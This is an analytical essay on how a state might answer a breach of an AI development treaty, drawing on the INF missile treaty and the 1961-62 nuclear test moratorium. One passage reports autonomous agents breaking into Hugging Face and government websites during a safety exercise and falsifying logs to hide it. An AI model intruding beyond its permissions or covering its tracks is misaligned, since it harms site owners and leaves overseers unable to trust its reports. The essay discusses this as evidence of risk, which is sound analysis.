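# Answering a breach of an AI agreement by racing, and the danger to the state that does it

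## What it means to answer an AI breach in kind

Some politicians and researchers want the leading AI powers to agree to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. US Senator Sanders (2026) urged President Trump in September to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compared the proposed treaty to the nuclear arms agreement Reagan and Gorbachev reached in the 1980s.

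Anyone who drafts an AI treaty has to decide what one side should do if the other cheats. The traditional response in arms control is to drop the same restraint that the cheater dropped. But the limits in an AI treaty exist to prevent accidents that could harm people everywhere, including in the country that caused them, so a government that responds by racing may endanger its own population as well as its rival's.

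### An invented breach

Suppose two states agree to cap the size of training runs. A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The states limit size because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Both shrink or cancel the projects that exceed the cap. Eighteen months later, one of them learns from a data centre's electricity use and from a defector that the other has finished a run four times the permitted size. The new model is already in use in a government laboratory, and nobody outside knows whether a second run has begun.

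The breacher is the state that broke the limit, and the responder is the state that must now decide what to do. The responder has roughly three options.

The other state can keep to its own cap and do nothing else, except perhaps protest. If the breacher carries on, the result is a lone race, in which only the breacher develops AI without limits.

A state can match a breach by letting its own laboratories start a training run larger than the agreement allows. This is in-kind retaliation, which means dropping the same restraint the other side dropped. If neither state then stops, they are in a mutual race. The responder could permit one run as large as the breacher's and then reimpose the cap, or it could scrap the cap altogether. The danger to itself would differ a good deal between the two.

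The responder can also keep its own cap and retaliate in another domain, through sanctions, export controls or sabotage of the breacher's data centres. This is called cross-domain retaliation. The United States already uses export controls against China for competitive reasons, without any breach. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump named one weakness of these controls a few days later, when he told reporters that if America would not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Another weakness is that a restriction already in force can't be imposed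 again as punishment, so a responder that has used its export controls for ordinary competition has less left to threaten with.

### Why agreements between states lean on reciprocity

A company that breaks a contract can expect a court to order damages and officials to collect them. States have no equivalent system. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. But under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty.

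An AI agreement lasts only while each government expects to do better by keeping it than by cheating. Let *g* be what a state would gain by cheating, *L* what it would lose if the other side replied, and *p* the chance that the other side both catches the breach and carries out the reply. A state gains on balance by cheating when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *g* is 10 and *L* is 30, a one-in-two chance of a reply means an expected loss of 15, which is enough to deter cheating. At one in four, the expected loss is 7.5, which is too small to deter it.

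In-kind retaliation is an attractive way to supply *L*. The responder needs no new weapons or allies. It takes back a freedom it had given up, and it can easily justify the size of its reply because the breacher chose that size. Losing the responder's restraint should also hurt the breacher, which presumably signed because it valued that restraint.

The weak point is *p*. A threat is credible if the threatener would still find it worthwhile to carry out after a breach. Before a breach, a government can promise any reply it likes, and if the promise works, the government never has to act on it. After a breach, the promise has already failed to deter it, and the government has to decide whether the reply is still worthwhile. If the reply would hurt the responder badly, a would-be breacher can work that out in advance and treat *p* as low. The danger of racing back therefore affects whether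 the agreement holds at all, as well as what happens after it fails.

### The claim that racing back endangers the responder

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its developers meant it to have. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but each can also occur without the other. A weak system may be misaligned but still under control, because its developers can notice the problem and switch it off. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, a responding state that relies on its own laboratories to build better-behaved systems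 than the breacher's addresses only part of the danger.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the breacher's training run carries some chance of a loss of control that would harm both countries, and that matching it adds a second such chance without removing the first. The new danger is on the responder's own soil, in laboratories that have just been told to hurry. Unlike a missile built to answer a missile, which is aimed at the other side, the responder's run threatens the responder, and would do so even if the breacher deleted its model tomorrow.

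There is small-scale evidence that AI can do harm in the country that built it. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists several US government pages and an Australian government portal among the sites OpenAI's agents intruded on. These incidents were far from catastrophic, so they support the part of the claim about where the harm can fall but give almost no guide to how large it might be.

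Fear of coming second still makes matching a breach tempting. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, quotes Trump as saying on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI of every kind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants development to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Neither man was discussing a broken treaty. But if a rival's lead is as dangerous as they suggest, a state that keeps to its cap after a breach also runs a risk, so the hazards of matching are not enough to settle the claim.

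By the time the responder chooses, the breacher may already be racing, so some danger is present whatever the responder does. The decision to match the breach should therefore be judged by the risk it adds, which is the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race minus the chance in a lone race. If a lone race carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a mutual race 13 per cent (both figures invented), matching would add three percentage points.

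### Three meanings of "self-defeating"

People who call racing back self-defeating may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim about answering a breach in kind is that it has some downside for the responder. A stronger claim is that it leaves the responder worse off than if it had kept to its cap and not answered the breach. A third claim is that it is worse for the responder than another available reply, such as sanctions.

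All three can be written with the same few quantities, each measured against doing nothing. Let *B* be what the responder gains by matching, which includes keeping up with the breacher, perhaps pushing it back to the cap, and being believed next time. Let *D* be what matching costs the responder, chiefly the added risk. Let *V* be the net gain from the best other reply. Matching is costly if *D* > 0, worse than doing nothing if *D* > *B*, and worse than another reply if *B* − *D* < *V*.

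Invented numbers show how the three come apart:

- With *B* at 20, *D* at 8 and *V* at 5, matching is costly and is still the best thing the responder can do.
- If *V* rises to 16, matching still beats doing nothing, by 12, but the responder would do better with sanctions.
- If *D* rises to 25 and *V* falls to −9, matching is worse than doing nothing, and yet a government whose voters will not tolerate inaction has no better reply left.

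The argument from accidents shows only that *D* is above zero. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and most punishments do some harm to the punisher, as when sanctions reduce the trade of the country that imposes them. Showing that a responder should never match requires estimating both *D* and *B*, or identifying a better reply. *B* is harder to estimate because much of it depends on how the breacher reacts. A short period of matching could have a large benefit if the breacher fears the responder's accidents as much as its own, since it might then return quickly to the cap, but a breacher that thinks it is about to win might speed up.

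### Where the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, neither of the two leading AI powers has announced an agreement that limits the development of AI, so they do not yet face the problem of how to answer a breach. They have a channel for reporting incidents, a dialogue, and some spoken understandings between their presidents.

The channel and the dialogue date from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They say the governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral channel for incidents, but they leave open what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a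 technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship could bear.

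On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use their AI dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). If one government broke its promise to report an incident, the other could answer in kind by ceasing to report too, which is a smaller step than restarting a dangerous programme.

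Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then announced in Washington the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that no details had followed about what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump had already told NBC that some guardrails, at least on a minimal basis, were a good thing, and when asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that the two leaders had not gone into definitions.

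The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement, reported by Bessent on 20 November, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers the use of AI and not its development, but it is the closest thing the two countries have to a restraint that one could break and the other could drop in reply. The reply would carry a similar danger, because a state that let its own machines launch operations would expose its own forces to those machines' mistakes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, expects such mistakes to cost lives repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone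 to reconsider".

American companies have since made firmer commitments in an accord with their own government, to which China is not a party. On 3 December the White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

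## The American answer to Russia's breach of the INF missile treaty

In August 2019 the United States left the INF treaty, which it said Russia had been breaking for years, and sixteen days later it tested a missile of the kind the treaty had banned. It was responding in kind, with a weapon designed to harm only the rival. Any harm the response did to the United States should therefore have come about differently from the harm people fear with AI.

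### The treaty and the accusation

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and banned both from possessing, producing or flight-testing such missiles again (Reagan Library, 1987). (A cruise missile flies under power like a small aircraft, while a ballistic missile climbs on a rocket and falls in an arc.) Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

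The ban did not mention research, so either side could design a forbidden missile as long as it did not produce or fly one. The treaty also let a state test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile at sea or in the air.

Russia used the fixed-launcher rule to conceal its breach, according to US intelligence. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing, Coats said that Russia first flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well past 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test might have looked permissible alone. Together, they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile that could fly a banned distance. By late 2018, Coats said, Russia had fielded multiple battalions of them.

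The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, 13 years after it took effect, and Coats dated the first tests to the late 2000s. American inspectors therefore had no right to check for a breach, and the accusation rested on intelligence. Coats complained that Russian officials kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the tests. An accuser in that position has to weigh proving the breach against protecting its sources, and a state that catches a secret AI training run might well face the same choice.

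Russia has always denied breaching the treaty. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, called the charge "totally unfounded" in December 2017 (Reif, 2018, *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy*). Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed until American officials published its Russian designation that year. It then said the missile's range was legal.

Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* lists three breaches of which Russia accused the United States. They concerned armed drones, ballistic missiles used as targets in missile-defence tests, and Aegis Ashore, a land-based missile-defence system. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the targets served only to test defences and that a drone "is not a cruise missile". The complaint about Aegis Ashore was harder to dismiss because its Mk-41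 launcher is a type that US warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials replied that the launchers ashore could not fire Tomahawks, partly because they would need software changes, according to Russia Matters.

Outsiders can't fully check the American case from public evidence, but some governments accepted it even though they badly wanted to keep the treaty. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" but blamed it on years of Russian violations, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), in the *American Journal of International Law*.

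### From complaint to missile

The United States was slow to respond. The Obama administration told Congress in late 2011 that it had evidence of prohibited tests, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and briefed its NATO allies in January 2014, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The administration made its accusation public in July 2014. The State Department's compliance report that month, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, found Russia in violation of its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a banned cruise missile. President Obama also wrote to Vladimir Putin about the violation, PBS (2014) reported. His administration considered military responses but chose a broader approach not tied to the missile.

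The Trump administration took the first step towards matching on 8 December 2017, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, when it announced research on a conventional ground-launched intermediate-range missile. The treaty allowed such research, and the administration promised to stop it if Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance". Congress had authorised $58 million for work on the missile. The administration combined the research with further talks and economic penalties for the organisations behind the 9M729, so the reply was partly cross-domain. Reif reported that 13 senators from both parties urged colleagues to withhold money for a new cruise missile, because developing one would cast doubt on America's own commitment to the treaty.

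The programme was a cheap and reversible threat. It let the United States show that it was serious without breaching the treaty. Russia could have ended the programme by giving up its missiles, but it kept them.

Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. In December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply. A White House fact sheet of 1 February 2019 declared "Enough is enough," citing nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings.

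On 2 February the United States gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. It also suspended its own obligations immediately, on the ground that Russia had committed a material breach. Russia could still save the treaty during those six months by destroying every 9M729 missile and its launchers. Trump argued in a White House statement that America could not be "the only country in the world unilaterally bound by this treaty".

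Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day and called his response "symmetrical". He ordered work on a land-based version of the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russian ships already carried, and on new, much faster land-based missiles. He told the defence ministry to do this without increasing its budget, as OSW's *Russia’s game of shadows around the INF* (2019) noted. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, wanted the new systems within two years, according to MPR News' *Russia says it will build new missile systems within 2 years* (2019).

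The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the US Defense Department fired a cruise missile from a mobile launcher on a Californian island, and it hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres (DSIAC, *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test*, 2019). The missile was a Tomahawk, fired from a Mk-41 launcher (Dahlgren, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*, 2019). The United States had now fired a Tomahawk on land from the type of launcher that Russia had been complaining about, though this did not prove that the Aegis Ashore site in Romania could have done the same.

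When Putin suspended the treaty, he promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. Shoigu repeated the offer on the day of the American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says No Plans to Install New Missiles Unless U.S. Deploys Them* (2019). The United States and NATO had little reason to trust it, since they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes later attempts to build on the offer. In October 2020 Putin suggested inspections in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of Aegis Ashore in Romania and Poland. Washington showed some willingness to talk in early 2022, but broke off the wider arms talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

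The United States then began sending launchers abroad. The Navy took a containerised version of the Mk-41 to the Danish island of Bornholm in 2023, and in 2024 the Army took Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines. That summer Washington announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, and Putin threatened to drop his moratorium in response, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium "have disappeared", in a statement quoted by The Kyiv Independent.

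The announcement probably changed less than it seemed to. In November 2024 Russia had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Three days before the Foreign Ministry's statement, Putin said serial production of it had begun.

### What the reply cost, and who paid

The reply had two stated aims, to bring Russia back into compliance and to deny it a military advantage, and it failed at the first. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* gives countering China as another reason for the decision. China had never joined the treaty, and the White House said it had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges. Part of *B*, the last section's term for the benefit of matching, came from a third country, so the American choice is weak evidence that a state would match a breach merely to punish it.

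Reif estimated in 2018 that developing and deploying a new missile would take years and several billion dollars. The United States presumably saved some of that time and money by starting with the Tomahawk, which it already had.

A larger worry was that the American reply would release Russia from its remaining limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reported that several analysts had warned that leaving arms control agreements could harm American security by removing all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. The Service's 2019 update mentions new sea-launched cruise missiles as another possible answer. The treaty permitted those, so the United States could have built up its own forces while Russia remained legally bound by the treaty, though Russia was already violating it.

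The analysts' warning is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, others arm too because they cannot be sure its aims are only defensive. Everyone may end up less safe, even if nobody wanted to attack. Aegis Ashore shows how this can start. The United States presented it as a missile defense system, but Russian officials believed its launchers could also fire offensive missiles.

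The evidence suggests that Russia would have built some of its later missiles even without the American reply. US intelligence thought that Russia had begun the 9M729 by the mid-2000s, long before that reply. Rose (2017), in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose*, told Congress that Russia had earlier proposed that both countries leave the treaty together, and the United States declined. Coats thought that Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty while keeping the United States bound by it. But Putin ordered new missiles on the day the United States suspended the treaty and explicitly tied their deployment to what America did next, which suggests that some of the building was a reaction. The American withdrawal removed a legal obstacle and gave Putin a public justification. It may also have increased the number of missiles, but nobody can say by how much.

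The loss of warning time mainly affected America's allies. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the 9M729 could reach European cities "within minutes" (in *Opening remarks*, he used its NATO name, SSC-8). A missile with a range of 5,500 kilometres cannot reach the American mainland from European Russia. Merkel said that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed essentially for Europe, "And we are left sitting there." Russia had deployed the 9M729 before the United States replied, so Russia was responsible for that threat. But the American reply contributed to the threat from any missiles that Russia added in response, especially ballistic ones like the Oreshnik, which leave less warning because they fly much faster than ordinary cruise missiles.

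A short warning time also raises the risk of war by mistake. A government that has a few minutes to decide whether a radar signal is real may fire back at an attack that never happened. American missiles near Russia put Russian commanders under that pressure, and the United States and its allies would be the targets if those commanders misread a signal.

Missiles can also kill the people who handle them. In January 1985 the motor of a Pershing II, one of the American missiles that the INF Treaty later abolished, caught fire at a base in Heilbronn, West Germany, and killed three American soldiers. An accident with a nuclear-armed missile could be far worse, but the missiles in the 2019 programme were conventional, so an accident with one would be a local disaster.

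### Harm through the rival and harm from one's own product

Only some of these drawbacks depend on how Russia reacts to the new American missiles. Suppose Russia had ignored them, building only the weapons it already planned and keeping its forces at the same readiness. The United States would still have paid for its missiles and run some risk of accidents at its bases. But the dangers from extra Russian missiles, shorter warning and nervous Russian commanders would not have arisen.

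So *D*, the burden of matching a breach, is *R* + *O*. *R* is the harm that comes through the rival's reaction, and *O* is the burden of the responder's own programme, including harm from what it builds. With the INF missiles, *O* was mostly money and the serious dangers were in *R*. Building missiles can therefore still harm the state that builds them, through the rival's reaction.

The claim that a responder's own AI training run endangers the responder, whatever the breacher does, concerns *O*. In this respect an AI system would be more like a nuclear test whose fallout drifts over the country that carried it out. An AI responder would also face *R*, because the breacher might hurry, and the added risk of a mutual race includes both *O* and *R*.

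The two parts call for different remedies. A state can bargain over harm that depends on a rival's decisions, and Putin's offer not to deploy first at least outlined a bargain, though NATO had good reason to doubt it. A responder could also build missiles and keep them in storage to avoid alarming anyone. Neither approach would make the responder's own AI system safer. A promise from the breacher would not correct a misaligned model in the responder's laboratory, and some of the danger may arise during training or testing, before there is a system to store.

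## The return to nuclear testing in 1961 and 1962

When a country tests a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, some of the radioactive fallout lands on its own people. President Kennedy accepted that harm in 1962, when he resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had ended a long pause in testing. Fallout causes harm however the rival reacts, so his decision is a closer precedent for an AI race than the INF missiles were.

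### A pause without a treaty

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban. The offer held only if the Soviet Union stopped too. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that Soviet tests had continued after that date. He could have withdrawn his offer, but the United States still held off testing, and the Soviet Union then tested nothing for almost three years.

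The American commitment to the moratorium was always short-term. In December 1959 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, suggested privately thinking of it as a week-to-week arrangement, according to *Memorandum of Meeting*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959) let the moratorium lapse in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. He said "We consider ourselves free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised only to announce any resumption in advance, but the United States did not yet resume testing.

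The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August 1961 that it was resuming nuclear tests. It exploded the first device on 1 September and carried out more than 40 tests over the next two months, mostly in the atmosphere. Kennedy put the largest at 58 megatons, equal to 58 million tons of TNT.

Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium, but whether it did is disputed. American diplomats expected Soviet officials to argue that the moratorium had never been a joint agreement, and that the United States had abandoned it in 1959 anyway. They also expected a complaint about France, which had begun testing in 1960 and which Moscow accused of testing for the Western bloc. Their list of these arguments is among the declassified papers in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and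 Disarmament*.

The Soviet Union had a reasonable case that the form of the moratorium left it free to resume testing. Nobody had signed anything, and the Soviet government gave notice before its first test, which is all Eisenhower had promised to do. But it had also pledged in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did so first, and whether it broke that pledge depends on whether France's tests counted as Western tests. The secret preparation angered American officials most. An intelligence briefer told them that the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961, while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The spoken understandings about AI between Trump and Xi would allow the same kind of argument, because neither side could point to an agreed text.

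Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, told his American counterpart over lunch in November 1961 that the Soviet Union had tested because it feared the United States was ahead.

### Testing underground first

Kennedy's first replies were diplomatic. After he met his security advisers on 31 August, the White House called the Soviet announcement "a form of atomic blackmail" and expressed confidence in the size of the American stockpile (Kennedy (1961), in *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*). His ambassador to the United Nations wanted to take the matter to the Security Council (Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*). On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban atmospheric tests immediately, without inspectors, and left the offer open until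 9 September. Tsarapkin answered by reading out the Soviet statement of 30 August, according to a chronology in an archive hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

On 5 September, while the offer was still open, Kennedy ordered tests in laboratories and underground, "with no fallout". The first American explosion followed in Nevada ten days later. By June 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, had carried out 32 tests in this series (another chronology from ICAAD).

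In an underground test, the surrounding rock traps most of the radioactive material. American and Soviet underground tests still sometimes vented gas and particles that crossed borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified records. But testing underground let Kennedy respond to the Soviet Union's return to testing without producing as much fallout as the Soviet tests did.

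Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much he gave up by testing only underground. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the difficulties in a November 1961 letter printed by the Office of the Historian. Engineers struggled to drill holes deep and wide enough for explosions much above 20 kilotons. In tunnels they might manage 100 kilotons, but only a few times a year. After one test, crews had dug for almost two months to reach a usable sample. Underground tests also could not show how a high-altitude nuclear explosion would affect radar, which mattered both for shooting down missiles and for getting missiles past a defence.

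Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought most of these troubles were part of learning a new technique. He argued that the most interesting new warheads, which were small enough for a missile to carry several, could be tested underground with some delay and extra expense. He agreed that explosions above a megaton would be nearly impossible to test underground, but he did not think the United States needed those tests much.

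Later experience favours Wiesner. After 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested only underground, yet they kept producing new warheads for decades. Underground testing therefore seems to have preserved most of the military benefit of matching, at least over the long run, though it left the questions about radar and missile defence open. The later section on company policies and treaty drafts considers whether a state could match an AI breach in a similarly contained way.

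### The argument over the atmosphere

In November 1961 Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, then spent the next four months deciding whether to carry them out. Seaborg's committee had reviewed 49 possible tests and recommended at least 27.

Wiesner thought that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, wrote the best case for testing. Brown conceded that a decision not to test in the atmosphere was "unlikely to prove fatal", and that one or two of the weapons development tests could not by themselves justify resuming. But he expected the series as a whole to make warheads lighter and missiles harder to stop. He also saw a small chance that one side would learn something decisive about explosions at high altitude, and he did not want the Soviet Union to be the only one investigating them.

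Wiesner replied that the tests would be useful but were "not critical or even very important" to American military strength. Carl Kaysen, the deputy national security adviser, said a Soviet lead would be slow to matter because a discovery in a test would take about five years to become a working, large-scale missile defence. The United States would see much of that work and could respond by building more missiles, which cost less than the defences against them.

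Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, proposed a conditional promise. Kennedy would announce that he was not resuming atmospheric tests, keep a full series ready, and begin it at once if the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again. Schlesinger thought this would delay American testing by six months at most. He feared that an American series would provoke another Soviet series and help the Soviet Union justify it, and that the new Soviet tests might cancel whatever the United States had gained.

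None of these men based his argument on fallout. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who set out the reasons for an atmospheric ban in January 1962, ranked fallout below slowing the arms race and winning the propaganda battle. Schlesinger thought foreigners worried less about fallout than about an arms race that nobody could control. In the last section's terms, the opponents of matching relied on *R*, the harm from the rival's reaction, and paid little attention to *O*, the burden of the responder's own programme, even though *O* now included a direct danger to American health.

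Supporters of testing discussed fallout only to dismiss it. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk wrote that he shared the president's concern about harming "even one individual", but he judged the hazard minimal compared with the dangers that might arise if others misunderstood American nuclear strength.

### Why Kennedy matched

Kennedy called himself "a great anti-tester" when he met Macmillan in Bermuda in December 1961. He told Macmillan that any Soviet lead was not yet decisive, but he worried about where things would stand in 1964 if the Soviets held another round of tests and the United States held none. "We could not get taken twice," he said, according to the American record in the Office of the Historian's collection.

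McNaughton tried to put a figure on that fear. The Soviet Union had gained about seven months by preparing in secret, and the United States could not recover them. If the United States now accepted a ban, it would waste a test series that was ready for April 1962, while the Soviet Union would probably not have an equally good one until the autumn of 1963. The United States would therefore lose about 18 months. If the Soviet Union then broke the ban by surprise, the United States would need another two or three months to start testing. McNaughton called this loss of around 20 months the big risk facing the president. He admitted that the months were figurative, but they illustrate what officials meant by being cheated again.

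Kennedy announced his decision on television on 2 March 1962, in an address published as The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He argued that if the Soviets kept testing and the West did not, they could build a force strong enough "to encourage aggressive designs". He denied testing for political or psychological reasons, but warned that Soviet leaders would see restraint as "a failure of will" and might seek another uninspected pause in which to prepare. That warning concerns America's future credibility, which is one of the benefits counted in *B*.

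He rejected the idea of keeping a test series on standby, saying his government had found it "impossible of execution". This was an overstatement. McNaughton, summarising a technical study that Seaborg and Wiesner had worked on, had reported that the United States could stay within three months of readiness indefinitely. The real difficulty was that good scientists would move to work they could finish, and the planned tests would get worse each year.

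Kennedy would still cancel the tests, due to begin in late April, if the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspections before then. Schlesinger had suggested much the same thing in January. Khrushchev replied that American tests in the atmosphere would force him to resume testing as well, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Threat To Resume Tests*, a newspaper report from that March.

The American series ran from April to November 1962, though Kennedy had hoped to finish within two or three months. The Soviet Union began another large series that August. Kaysen had predicted that American tests would provoke a Soviet response, while Rusk had predicted that the Soviet Union would test again whatever the United States did. The outcome fits both predictions, so it can't show how much of the second Soviet series Kennedy caused. Any Soviet tests he did cause harmed Americans directly, because their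 fallout spread around the northern hemisphere.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground (National Security Archive (2003)). Kennedy's decision to match the Soviet tests may not be what brought the Soviet Union to agree, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Washington and Moscow, and each had just finished a big series of tests.

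In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, which made matching their tests stated American policy again. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations for Russian tests. The 1963 treaty still binds both countries, so either could lawfully set off a nuclear explosion only underground.

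### How much harm the fallout did

Kennedy told Americans that the total effects of the Pacific series would be about 1 per cent of those of natural background radiation, which everyone receives from rocks, air and space. He said the exposure would be less than a fiftieth of the difference a person could experience by moving from one part of the country to another. He also said he regretted that "even one additional individual's health" might be at risk.

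Kennedy did not say how many cancers the tests would cause, but his percentage allows a rough calculation. It assumes that natural background radiation gave each of 186 million Americans a thousandth of a sievert (the unit of radiation dose) a year, and that each sievert spread across a population causes 0.05 fatal cancers, a figure commonly used today. The series would eventually kill about 90 Americans if Kennedy meant 1 per cent of one year's background, or about 2,800 if he meant 1 per cent of 30 years' background. Both figures also assume that very small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which scientists still debate.

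Later official estimates mostly combine tests by several countries over many years. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation found that the average dose from all atmospheric tests peaked in 1963, just after the 1961 and 1962 tests, at a little over 0.1 millisieverts for the year, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation as now measured. Much of that dose came from the Soviet tests, which were larger. In 2005 two American health agencies estimated that fallout from American and foreign tests between 1951 and 1962 might eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, counting only radiation from outside the body. Nobody can identify the victims, because these cancers can't be distinguished from others.

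The best-known American figures come from the US National Cancer Institute, which studied radioactive iodine that fell on pasture after tests in Nevada and reached children through cows' milk. The institute estimated that this iodine would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of them treatable. Most of the iodine came from explosions in the 1950s, so most of those cancers did not result from the decision to match the Soviet Union in 1962.

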